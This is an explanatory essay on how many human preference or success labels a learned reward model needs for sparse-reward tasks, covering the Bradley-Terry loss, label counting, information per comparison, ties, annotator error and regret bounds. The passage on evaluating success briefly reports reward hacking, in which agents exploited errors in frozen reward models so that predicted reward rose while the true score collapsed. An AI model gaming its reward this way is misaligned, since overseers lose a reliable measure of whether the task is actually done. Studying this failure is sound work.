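# How many human-labelled trajectories does a learned reward model need to solve a sparse-reward task?

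## What counts as a label, and what counts as solving the task?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of its environment, such as a camera image or the angles of a robot arm's joints, and takes an action. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions. The sequence of observations and actions in one run is a trajectory. The environment also returns a number at each step, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

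For a robot arm that has to open a door, the simplest reward is 1 when the door is open and 0 otherwise. A sparse reward like this is zero almost everywhere and positive only at the goal or at some rare step towards it. An untrained arm moves at random and almost never turns the handle and then pulls, so nearly every trajectory earns nothing and the algorithm has no basis for preferring one of these to another. A dense reward changes at nearly every step, for instance with the distance between gripper and handle. It is much easier to learn from, but somebody has to write it and the robot has to be able to measure it. Sparse rewards are easy to provide but often too weak to train on, as Lee, Smith and Abbeel noted in *PEBBLE* (2021), while dense ones can require extra hardware, such as accelerometers that detect the door's movement.

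Someone who can't write a formula for good door-opening can still see that one attempt came closer than another. Having a person score every step is impractical, because agents often need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. But a person can judge a small sample, and a second neural network, the reward model, can learn from those judgements to score everything else. How large the sample must be depends on what counts as a judgement and what counts as solving the task.

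### The training loop

The usual method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) and runs three processes in parallel.

The agent's policy produces trajectories, the reward model predicts a reward for each step, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total predicted reward. This process does not use the environment's own reward.

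Meanwhile, software cuts one- or two-second clips from the trajectories and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or clicks "can't tell", which discards the pair. The contractors who did this work were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore what the agent did before the clip began. In the door task, a clip that starts with the gripper already on the handle therefore earns no credit for the approach.

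The third process fits the reward model to all the answers so far. The agent then trains on the updated model, and the next clips show its new behaviour. The first clips show only flailing, because they come from an untrained policy. In the simulated robotics tasks, a quarter of all comparisons used such clips. Labelling slows down as training goes on but doesn't stop. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

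### How a comparison becomes a reward

A person's answer is a choice between two clips, while the agent needs a number at every step. The bridge is a statistical model of paired comparisons which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $\hat r$ for the reward that the reward model predicts at one step, and $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the sums of $\hat r$ over clips A and B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is

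$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the totals enters. Chess ratings work in the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points gives the odds of a win. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

$$L = -\mu \ln P(A \succ B) - (1-\mu) \ln P(B \succ A)$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and 0.5 for a tie.

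Suppose that in clip A the gripper brushes the door handle and in clip B it swings through empty air. The half-trained reward model gives A a total of 1.2 and B a total of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chooses B, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and for a tie it is halfway between, at 0.81. The size of the correction depends on the slope of the loss with respect to $R_A - R_B$, which is $P(A \succ B) - \mu$. The slope is −0.27 if the person chooses A and +0.73 if the person chooses B, so the unexpected choice produces a correction almost three times as large as the expected one. If the model already scores two clips equally, a tie gives a slope of zero.

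One comparison constrains only the total reward of each clip, not the rewards of individual steps. If a clip contains 25 steps, the network can learn which of them deserved the credit only from many comparisons in which similar moments recur. Comparisons also don't fix the absolute level of reward, because adding the same constant to every step's reward leaves every prediction unchanged when the clips are equally long. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised the reward model's output before the agent trained on it.

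People also misclick, so the 2017 recipe assumes that one answer in ten is random, which amounts to replacing $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$ in the loss. This limits the loss from any single answer to −ln 0.05, about 3. Without the correction, a single misclick could produce an almost unlimited loss when the model is confident in the other answer.

Researchers still use the same formula. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) train robot reward models on it in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) also use it in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, but they adjust $\mu$ and ask for the reason behind each choice. An ordinary preference might set $\mu$ to 0.75, and a preference against an unsafe clip might set it to 1, so that safety influences the reward model more than speed does.

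### What one label is

A label is one human judgement, and the most common kind in this work is the comparison. Success labels also matter for sparse tasks. To give one, a person looks at a single state, clip or trajectory and marks whether it shows the goal achieved. With enough of these labels, a classifier can learn to recognise, for example, an open door, and its output can serve as the reward. Success labels are easy to give, but the reward from a classifier trained on them is sparse too. Lee and colleagues object that such a classifier learns what goal states look like but little about how to reach them. Comparisons can show how to reach the goal, if the person sees a difference worth reporting.

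Labels come in many other formats. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models six. The robotics papers surveyed in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) also collect numerical ratings, corrections and demonstrations (trajectories in which a person performs the task).

Often the labels come from a scripted teacher, a program that looks up the task's true reward and uses it to answer each query instantly and without mistakes. Most robotics research on preferences uses one because human answers cost too much, according to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026). Many published label counts are therefore the number needed from an annotator who never tires or makes mistakes. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, real people were between half as efficient and equally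 efficient as the script on the robotics tasks, except on a simulated four-legged robot. There they did better than the script, apparently because they had been told to put standing upright first.

### Counting labels

"Number of labelled trajectories" is an ambiguous measure. Coroiu and colleagues found that the total number of data points was the most studied measure of human feedback in the 20 papers they reviewed, but a data point can be a comparison, a clip, a frame or a whole episode. These units differ greatly in size, as a single training run shows. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents for 50 million steps on a full schedule of 6,800 comparisons. The agents took about 15 steps per second of game time, so a 25-step clip lasted 1.7 seconds.

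| Unit | Amount in one full run | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 6,800 | |
| Clips shown | 13,600 | 2 per comparison |
| Agent steps judged | at most 340,000 | 25 per clip |
| Game frames covered | at most 1.36 million | 4 per agent step |
| Footage | about 6.3 hours | 15 steps a second |
| Labelling time | about 9 hours | 750 labels an hour |
| Long trajectories sampled | 500, plus the initial ones | 1 per training iteration |

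So the same run used 500, 6,800 or 13,600 labelled trajectories, depending on how they are counted. Comparisons and hours are the safest units. Frames are the worst, because the frame rate depends on the simulator. A 1.5-second clip was 15 to 60 time steps in the robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, and 50 in *CLARIFY* (2025), a later preference-learning method whose authors labelled 20 or 100 pairs per run themselves.

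Published labelling rates agree fairly well. Contractors for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds on an average query, or 720 to 1,200 queries an hour. Ibarz and colleagues report 750 an hour, or 4.8 seconds each. At these rates, one person would need between 50 minutes and an hour and a half to compare a thousand pairs of short clips without breaks.

These rates hold for clips of a second or two and shouldn't be applied to whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues found that people spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was happening, and that beyond a certain length the time grew in proportion to the clip. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips but less per frame, so they chose the shortest clips for which judging time was already proportional to length. Clip length greatly affects the number of labels. Christiano and colleagues gathered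 roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work in which people judged whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time, so their method would look wasteful if judged on label counts alone.

Torne and colleagues went back to comparing whole trajectories, but collected several labels per comparison. Their annotators judge two complete robot runs on as many criteria as they like, such as speed, care and hygiene, and give a separate answer for each. For a task in which a robot plates a piece of toast, 295 pairs of trajectories yielded more than 1,477 labels, about five per pair. When annotators gave only one overall verdict per pair, each label took roughly 50% longer to collect, because watching the video then produced only one answer. Counting labels rather than pairs matches the reward model's loss, which has one term per label, but five verdicts on the same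 two runs surely overlap more than verdicts on five different pairs would.

Some robotics work doesn't count judgements. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) measures human effort as the share of robot steps during which a person intervenes, which averages 32.3% for its own method. That share can't be reliably converted into a number of comparisons. Hours of human attention would be a common measure, where papers report them.

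### Why the number matters for oversight

The 340,000 steps in the table are 0.7% of the agent's 50 million. At 15 steps a second, the agent played for about 926 hours, and a person would have judged a little over six of them. The reward for the rest came from a network's prediction of the person's judgment.

This ratio was the point of the 2017 work. Christiano and colleagues wanted people to be able to steer agents towards goals that they can recognise but can't program or demonstrate, which is only practical if the label budget, the total number of labels used in one run, stays small. They judged that their budget was small enough. Five thousand labels came to about 36 dollars of labour at the US minimum wage, against about 25 dollars of computing. But if a harder task needs a hundred times as many labels, the same method stops being cheap, and people oversee the agent less or not at all.

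### What "solved" can mean

A low label count is only impressive if the task got done, and papers test this in ways that can disagree badly.

The easiest test is whether the reward model predicts labels it wasn't trained on. Ibarz and colleagues set aside 1/e of their comparisons (about 37%) for this, so only about 4,300 of 6,800 labels directly trained the model. This test is a poor measure of success on sparse tasks because many comparisons can be ties, and a tie has a minimum loss of ln 2, or 0.693, however good the model is. Suppose 95 of every 100 comparisons are ties because the door is shut in both clips. A useless model that gives every clip the same reward has an average loss of 0.693, and a perfect one has about 0.658.

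How closely a reward model fits its labels is a poor guide to how the agent will behave. In the driving game Enduro, the reward model of Ibarz and colleagues had a training loss more than four times the attainable minimum, yet the agent played well because the model had learned the events that mattered, such as crashes, and missed only trivial differences in speed. But when they froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them, the agents in three games learned to exploit the models' errors. Predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, a failure known as reward hacking.

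A stricter test compares the agent with an otherwise identical one trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues use this standard for tasks where a true reward exists, and Lee and colleagues use it for walking and running. It isolates the performance lost by learning the reward from labels, but it shows whether the agent solved the task only if the comparison agent performs well. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where points are rare, Ibarz and colleagues report a score of 3,000 for their agent with demonstrations and a scripted teacher, and 4,640 for the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Their agent reached about two thirds of the comparison score, but the human expert whose demonstrations both agents learned from averaged 33,220. On a sparse task, the agent trained on the true reward may fail outright, and then an agent that makes no progress can match it.

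A door-opening policy should be judged by how often the door ends up open. Lee and colleagues score their manipulation tasks by success rate, as do most of the recent robot papers, but they differ on how high a rate is enough. The intervention-based method above averages 82.5% over five real tasks and reaches 62.5% on the hardest, an assembly task. Small test sets also make the measured rates uncertain. Torne and colleagues run each method 20 times per real-world task, and 18 successes in 20 would be compatible with a true success rate from about 68% to 99%. Where no sensor can detect that the door is open, a person has to judge the test runs too, so those 20 verdicts are also success labels, on top of the ones that trained the reward model.

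## How much does a label teach when success is rare?

Suppose an untrained robot arm opens a door in one run out of a thousand. A person who compares two of its runs, judging only by whether the door ended up open, will almost always see two shut doors and label the pair a tie. How much a reward model can learn from a given number of labels therefore depends on the success rate p, the probability that a clip drawn from the agent's current behaviour shows success.

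### How often two clips differ

Take two clips at random from the same policy. The first succeeds and the second fails with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely. The share of comparisons in which one clip is truly better is therefore

$$q = 2p(1-p)$$

The informative comparisons are those in which one trajectory succeeds and the other fails. If each trajectory succeeds independently with probability p, their share is q = 2p(1 − p). When p is small, q is about 2p, so an agent that succeeds a tenth as often yields about a tenth as many informative comparisons. The share peaks at one half, when p is one half, and falls as the agent improves further, because both trajectories then usually succeed.

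The table applies the formula to 700 comparisons, the number Christiano and colleagues asked people to judge for each simulated robotics task. It also shows how much information a single label gives, in bits. One bit is the information in one fair coin toss.

| Success rate p | Informative comparisons out of 700 | Bits per success label | Bits per comparison | Bits per clip compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
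| 0.001 | 1.4 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 0.081 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| 0.05 | 67 | 0.286 | 0.548 | 0.274 |
| 0.5 | 350 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

A success label has two possible values, and its average information, or entropy, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A labeller comparing two clips can prefer the first, prefer the second or call a tie. If a share q of comparisons aren't ties, learning whether a comparison is a tie gives H(q) bits on average. When it isn't a tie, either clip is equally likely to be the better one, so learning which gives one more bit. The average total is H(q) + q bits per comparison.

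At low success rates, a comparison gives about twice as much information as a success label but requires watching two clips, so the information per clip is about the same. Two clips have four possible results, and a comparison records two of them (both succeed, both fail) as a tie. When success is rare, two clips almost never both succeed, so combining these results loses almost no information. At a success rate of p = 0.001, a person has to watch about 88 clips to provide one bit of information, whether they label or compare them.

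The essay *bits per sample* applies the same entropy formula to language models that learn from pass-or-fail rewards. It also argues that if training follows a power law, raising the pass rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as much computing as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A model that starts with a pass rate near zero would then spend most of its training at pass rates so low that each result carries almost no information.

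Bits are a crude measure of how much a label teaches, though. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, tries to explain why language models often improve a great deal within ten training steps on pass-or-fail rewards. It suggests that the few bits these rewards provide bear directly on the task, and that a pretrained model is already only a few bits away from doing it. It accepts that the model must first reach a reasonable pass rate by other means. A robot arm that starts from random movement doesn't have this advantage.

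### What a tie still teaches

A tie pulls the predicted totals of the two clips together. An untrained network scores clips roughly at random, so it might give a high reward for holding the gripper near the ceiling, and the agent would then learn to hold it there. Suppose a person calls a tie between such a clip and one in which the arm lies still, and the model's totals for them are 1 apart. The slope of the loss is 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23, and the update narrows the gap. Ties therefore flatten the reward across failed behaviour and stop the agent from learning behaviour that scored well only by chance. But once all failed clips score the same, more ties between them cannot teach the network that an open door is better.

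Statisticians have studied this imbalance in the closely related problem of predicting rare yes-or-no events. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, used 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 recorded a war. In logistic regression, an observation's weight in the precision of the estimates is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the predicted probability of the event. For two countries with hardly any relations, π is close to zero and so is the weight. War tends to break out where π is larger, so each observed war usually contributes more. King and Zeng concluded that researchers could leave out nearly 300,000 of the peaceful observations with little effect on their findings.

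Wang (2020) proved a limiting version of this in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*. As the data grow and events become rarer, the error of the estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of events rather than the number of observations. Discarding most of the non-events loses no precision in the limit, provided that those left still far outnumber the events. Duplicating the events takes more computing and doesn't improve the estimates, and it can make them worse.

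Both results concern a model with a fixed, modest number of parameters, and Wang's also needs a large number of events. A neural reward model with 1.4 informative comparisons is far from meeting these conditions. The practical saving doesn't carry over either, because King and Zeng's researchers can get a list of wars before they collect anything else, but a person has to watch a pair of clips to find out that it's a tie. Dropping ties therefore saves a little money on computing but no labelling time.

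The problem gets worse when labellers can't report a tie. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) studies language-model answers under the assumption that people who can't report a tie pick one at random. The learned reward then misjudges how strong the preferences are. At a success rate of p = 0.001, a forced choice on 700 pairs would produce about 699 random choices and one or two real preferences.

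### Mistakes can outnumber successes

The 2017 method assumes that one answer in ten is random. When one clip is better, half of those random answers pick it by chance, so 5% of all answers name the wrong clip. This is at the low end of the 5 to 10% error rate that Ibarz and colleagues measured in their own annotators.

Suppose that 5% of all 700 answers, or 35, are false orderings, most of them preferences reported where the truth is a tie. The number of true orderings is then 1.4 at a success rate of 0.001, 63 at 0.05 and about 333 at 0.5. True and false orderings are equal in number at a success rate of about 0.027, and below that most of the preferences in the data are mistakes.

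The ratio of 35 false orderings to 1.4 true ones somewhat overstates the damage, because careless mistakes are spread over all sorts of clips and partly cancel out, while the true orderings all rank open doors higher. Checking for mistakes would also take little work. Nearly all the answers are ties, so a second person could recheck only the 36 or so that aren't. If the two people's mistakes were independent, only about one false ordering would remain. However, rechecking can't produce more successes, and it wouldn't catch mistakes that people make consistently.

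### Ties in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues report this shortage in two of their nine Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a "high proportion" of the compared pairs were ties in which neither clip contained any reward. They plot the lowest attainable loss rather than the percentage of ties. Only ties raise this loss, and a value of 0.62, for instance, would mean that nine pairs in ten were ties. They also give the shortage of informative labels as one reason sparse rewards are harder to learn from preferences.

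Ties were less of a problem for Christiano and colleagues. They report in a footnote that pairs in which both clips had zero reward were relatively common in Atari games with sparse rewards, but that ties "never made up a large majority" of their data and remain a significant source of information as long as they aren't too common. Their seven games didn't include Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, which Ibarz and colleagues added because those games are hard to explore.

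Christiano and colleagues say that comparing clips instead of single states helped, and the yield formula shows why. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of a reward. If people compared single steps, 2% of comparisons would be informative. A 25-step clip has a 22% chance of containing at least one reward, so 35% of clip comparisons would pair a rewarded clip with an unrewarded one.

Longer clips don't solve the problem in Montezuma's Revenge. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, estimate that random play earns about one reward per half a million steps. If these are the same steps that make up a clip, one 25-step clip in 20,000 contains a reward, and one comparison in 10,000 is informative. At 750 comparisons an hour, a person would work for more than 13 hours per informative comparison. Ibarz and colleagues' agents did better than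 random from the start when they had demonstrations to copy, and made no progress in this game without them.

Even an informative comparison may not be about the goal. The scripted teachers in both projects also applied a penalty when a game ended, in every game but Pong. Some of the clear answers in Montezuma's Revenge may have taught the reward model to penalize dying, which does little to help the agent find the first key.

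Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person comparing clips provides only "a few hundred bits per hour". If that means 200 to 400 bits, each comparison provides 0.27 to 0.53 bits at 750 comparisons an hour. The formula gives those values for success rates of about 2 to 5%, which is a plausible range for an agent that scores now and then. At a success rate of 0.1%, the same hour of work would provide 17 bits.

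### A chain of six steps

Success is often rare because a task needs several things to go right in a row. Salimans and Chen give the example of the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. To reach it, the agent has to get down a ladder, down a rope and down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The probability of reaching the key is the product of the probabilities of these five steps, which is far smaller than any one of them. In their toy version, the "blind cliff walk", one of two actions leads to the next position and the other sends the agent over the edge and back to the start. With N positions, random play needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the reward, while an agent that learns one position at a time needs on the order of N².

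Suppose the same kind of task has six steps with four possible actions at each, only one of which is right, and any wrong action ends the run. A random agent finishes with probability p = (1/4)⁶, or 1 in 4,096. If people judge only whether a run finished, comparing two runs is informative only when exactly one of them did. This happens with probability 2p(1 − p), or about 1 in 2,050, so getting ten informative comparisons takes about 20,500 queries.

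If people judge progress instead, they prefer the run that got further. A quarter of the runs choose the right action at the first step, so exactly one of the two runs gets past it in 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 37.5% of comparisons, and collecting ten informative comparisons takes about 27 queries. The agent then trains until it masters the first step. Every run now reaches the second step and a quarter get past it, so that step also takes about 27 queries, and all six steps take about 160.

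| Steps in the chain | Queries if people judge the outcome | Labelling time | Queries if people judge progress | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,285 | 1.7 hours | 107 | 9 minutes |
| 6 | 20,500 | 27 hours | 160 | 13 minutes |
| 8 | 328,000 | 437 hours | 213 | 17 minutes |

The times again assume 750 queries an hour. Each extra step multiplies the first bill by four and adds 27 queries to the second.

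Ten informative comparisons per lesson is an arbitrary number, and it is too many for this toy example when people judge the outcome. Any wrong action ends the run, so a finished run reveals all six right actions, and a learner given the rules would need only one such run. Finding one would still take about 2,050 queries on average. The example also assumes that annotators make no mistakes, that every clip shows a whole run, and that learning one step doesn't help with the next.

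The most important assumption is that the agent masters each step before the next. Suppose people judged progress but compared only runs of the untrained agent. About 40% of the comparisons would be informative, but 70% of those would only compare a run with one right action to a run with none. Only about one comparison in 2,050 would be between a finished run and an unfinished one. People therefore need to keep comparing new runs as the agent improves. Mastery doesn't have to be perfect. If the agent performs each earlier step correctly only 90% of the time, the total rises from 160 to about 196.

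*RIME* (2024), a method for learning from faulty preferences, describes the same problem at the start of training. A random policy often produces uninformative pairs, so even basic progress takes many queries. In the chain, progress judgements help from the first comparison because a quarter of random runs get the first step right. If only one in a thousand did, the first step alone would take about 5,000 queries.

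### When people can and can't judge progress

Some experiments suggest that judging progress works outside toy problems. In Enduro, an agent rarely learns to overtake through random exploration. Christiano and colleagues' annotators tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the agent trained on their answers beat one trained with the same algorithm on the true score. A scripted teacher can't reward progress this way when the reward is sparse, because it scores every failed run the same.

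*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) made a more controlled comparison with language models that solve mathematics problems. It sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained reward models on the same solutions with different labels, which came from a large reward model instead of people. At every amount of data, reward models trained on a verdict for every step clearly beat those trained on a single verdict for the whole solution. But each solution has many steps, so the models trained on step verdicts also received more labels, and the result isn't evidence that one step label teaches more than one whole-solution label.

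People can judge progress only if it is visible and they can recognise it. Christiano and colleagues had their Atari annotators play each game for five minutes first, because short clips often don't show what a game is about. A combination lock shows no progress, because five right digits out of six look exactly like none. People can also be wrong about what counts as progress. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, annotators favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, and the resulting rewards led it into fruitless repetition.

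*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives further cases where intermediate checks fail. An odd-looking step in a proof may be valid in context, and some components can't be tested until the product is assembled. Even where checks are possible, the reward built from them has to match the objective. A 100-step process with 99% accuracy at each step gets 99 steps right on average but finishes without an error only 37% of the time. A reward that adds up the correct steps would give that process a nearly perfect score.

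Emadi proves that when only the outcome is available, the number of samples needed to evaluate an early step grows exponentially with the number of steps after it. Each later step makes it harder to tell a good beginning from a bad one. In one example, a factory makes wafers in 50 stages and tests 10,000 of them at the end. If 85% of the signal survives each stage, the final test can assess only about the last 47 stages. At 90%, it could assess up to 72 stages, which is more than the whole process.

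This is compatible with *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), which finds no inherent statistical gap between labels on outcomes and labels on steps. That result requires a coverage condition: the data must contain enough of the situations that a good policy would meet. Emadi says his setting does not meet this condition. The chain does not meet it either, because only 1 in 4,096 of the random agent's runs finishes, and every added step divides that share by four.

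## What do the mathematical results say about the number of labels?

The discussion so far takes the success rate as given, but a learning agent can also choose what to try next. Several theorems bound the number of labelled runs it needs if it chooses well. They apply to small environments with finitely many states and actions, such as a robot on a grid, where each run (an episode) lasts a fixed number of steps H.

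### From regret to a number of labels

Most of these theorems bound the regret, the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best possible policy while it learns. Suppose the best policy opens a door in 90% of runs and the agent's current policy opens it in 20%. That run adds 0.7 to the regret. If $V^\star$ is the value of the best policy and $V_t$ the value of the policy used in run t, the regret over N runs is

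$$R(N) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} (V^\star - V_t)$$

An agent that never improves has a regret proportional to N. If an algorithm guarantees a regret of at most C√N, its average shortfall per run is at most C/√N. An average shortfall of ε therefore takes at most

$$N = \left(\frac{C}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

labelled runs. With C = 10, that is 10,000 runs for an average shortfall of 0.1 and 40,000 for 0.05. The average includes the agent's clumsy early runs, so its latest policy is usually better than this, but the bound doesn't guarantee it. Some algorithms only guarantee a regret of C times N^(2/3). The number of runs is then (C/ε)³, or a million in the same example.

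An upper bound of this kind shows that a given number of labels is enough, but only a lower bound can show that no algorithm can succeed with fewer.

### One success label per run

The closest match to a sparse-reward task comes from Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*. Their agent receives a single success label at the end of each run, so N counts runs and labels alike. They describe a trajectory τ by a list of d numbers, its features φ(τ), and assume that the probability of a "success" label is

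$$P(\text{success} \mid \tau) = \mu(w \cdot \phi(\tau)), \qquad \mu(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the same S-shaped curve that turns a difference in reward into a preference. The agent is given the features but not the weights w. Chatterji and colleagues also assume that the feature vector has length at most 1 and that w has length at most B, where B is also given to the agent.

After each run, the algorithm fits w to all the labels so far and estimates from experience where each action leads. It then adds two bonuses to the predicted probability of success, one for combinations of features that have rarely been labelled and one for actions that the agent has rarely tried. The next policy is the one with the highest total. The bonuses therefore steer the agent towards unfamiliar behaviour, so it doesn't have to find the goal by chance.

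With S states and A actions, the regret is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$\left[H\sqrt{(H+S)SA} + H^2 + \sqrt{\kappa d}\,\left(d^3 + B^{3/2}\right)\right]\sqrt{N}$$

plus a term that hardly grows with N. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The terms in H, S and A are the cost of learning how the environment works, and the last term is the cost of learning what people want.

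The constant κ measures how flat the S-curve can get. It is the largest possible value of 1/μ′, where μ′ = P(1 − P) is the slope of the curve. If every label were a coin toss, κ would be 4. If people mark 95% of successes and 5% of failures as successes, it is about 21, and if they are right 99.9% of the time, it is about 1,000. On a flat stretch of the curve, two runs with different scores get almost the same labels, so the labels provide little information about the difference.

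If d³ is much larger than B^(3/2), the last term alone gives about κd⁷/ε² labels. With ten features, labellers who are right 95% of the time and an average shortfall of 0.1, that is 21 billion labels. Doubling the number of features multiplies this number by 128. The formula is useless for forecasting how many labels are needed in practice, since Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on 700 comparisons.

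The bound may also overstate how fast the number of labels grows with κ. Raising labellers' accuracy from 95% to 99.9% increases κ, and with it the bound, almost fiftyfold, but it would be strange if more accurate labellers had to label fifty times as many trajectories. Chatterji and colleagues prove no matching lower bound, so some of this growth may come from their method of proof.

Their algorithm also has to search for the best optimistic policy before every run, which may take an impractical amount of computing. They offer a tractable version for cases where the features add up over the steps of a run and the agent can reach every combination of them. That version spends a shrinking share of its runs on pure exploration. Its regret grows with N^(2/3), so it needs more labels than the original algorithm for the same guarantee.

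The paper's experiment doesn't test either algorithm. It trains an agent on a grid of 10 by 15 cells with an ordinary policy-gradient method, which makes successful behaviour more likely. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it spends the last three of its 30 steps at or next to the goal. It learns, but random movement on such a small grid sometimes ends near the goal anyway.

### Total scores instead of success labels

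A person could give each run a score. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies an agent that receives only the sum of the rewards in each run, plus random noise. Each run gives one equation, in which the unknowns are the rewards for each state-action pair, the coefficients are the number of times the agent took each action in each state, and the total is the score. If two runs differ in only one step, the gap between their scores estimates the difference in reward at that step. With enough varied runs, least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to noisy data, estimates all the rewards.

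The grid above has 150 cells and four moves, so there are 600 unknown rewards. The table shows how many scored runs the leading term of each bound implies for an average shortfall of 10% of the highest possible total. It assumes that the reward for each step is at most 1 and that the agent already knows how its moves work, and it again leaves out constants and logarithms. The last two rows use results from *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025).

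| Result | Leading term of the regret | Scored runs on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, hard to compute | SAH√N | 36 million |
| Efroni and colleagues, practical to compute | (SA)^(3/2) H√N | 22 billion |
| Du and colleagues, upper bound | SA√(HN) | 1.2 million |
| Du and colleagues, lower bound | √(SAHN) | 2,000 |

The hardest such grid needs somewhere between 2,000 and 1.2 million labels, a wide range for such a small problem. The algorithm behind the third row also starts with an exploration phase whose length grows with H⁴, which would take up most of a short training run.

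In a sparse task, no run earns more than 1 in total, so allowing an error of 3 (10% of the maximum of 30) is meaningless. For an average shortfall of 0.1, the lower bound rises from 2,000 to 1.8 million runs. But that figure assumes random noise in the reward of every step. A person who sees that the door is shut can score the whole run zero, so the label need not contain noise from 30 steps.

*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti et al., 2025) tests a compromise in which a person rates each run on a scale with K levels. Unlike a success label, this rating can record partial progress. In the main test, an agent on an 8 by 8 grid has to collect three coins and then reach a goal, and each coin raises the rating. The agent learned the task in an experiment with 6,000 rated runs. However, it had a good deal of help, because it knew how its moves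 worked and its seven features included the distance to the goal and whether it had picked up each coin.

Their theorem doesn't show that richer ratings save labels. The regret again grows with √N, and its constant contains a factor of e^(8B), so the number of runs needed contains a factor of e^(16B), which is 8.9 million for B = 1. The proof also needs a matrix built from the features to be invertible, but the matrix as defined never is, because adding the same vector to the weights of all K levels changes no probability. Fixing the weights of one level at zero would probably repair this.

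### How long should a clip be?

Du and colleagues cut each run into m clips of equal length and collect a label for every clip. When the labels are binary, thumbs up or thumbs down, their upper bound on the regret contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where r_max is the largest reward that a single step can pay. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size in the worst case. If H r_max is 10, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, with one label per run and e, or about 2.7, with five.

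This follows from the S-curve. If a whole run can earn 10 points, a good run and a slightly better one both get a thumbs up more than 99.99% of the time, so the labels can't show which is better. A fifth of a run earns at most 2 points, where the curve is still fairly steep, so a slightly better fifth gets a thumbs up noticeably more often.

The example used to prove the lower bound shows where the benefit ends. In this example, the right action leads to a state that gives a reward of r_max at every step, and a wrong action leads to one that gives slightly less. A clip's total reward is therefore about x = H r_max/m. The gap in total reward between good and bad clips is proportional to x, and the information in one label is proportional to x²μ′(x).

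| Clips per run | Largest clip total | Exponential factor | Information per label, relative to one label per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 148 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 37 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.7 | 93 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 43 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.5 |

Very short clips have total rewards so close to zero that each label is nearly random, which is the opposite of the problem with very long clips. The exponential factor doesn't reflect this, because it always falls as clips get shorter.

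Du and colleagues found that regret fell rapidly as the number of clips increased in simulations with nine states, 100 steps per run and a maximum of 0.5 points per step. The formula gives a factor of 72 billion for one label per run and 3.5 for 20 labels per run.

With summed scores, the number of clips per run hardly matters in either the theorem or the simulations. Ten subtotals contain more detail than one total, but each covers only a tenth of the run, and the goal is to estimate the whole run's reward, so the two effects cancel out. The case for short clips therefore depends on people giving yes-or-no answers instead of measurements.

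#### Does this worst case apply to sparse tasks?

Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0. Then r_max is 1, and the formula gives a factor of e²⁵ for a 50-step run, although no run's total reward can exceed 1. Totals between 0 and 1 lie on the steep part of the curve, where the slope is between 0.20 and 0.25. The reason for the exponential factor therefore doesn't apply here, and splitting the run into shorter pieces would help little.

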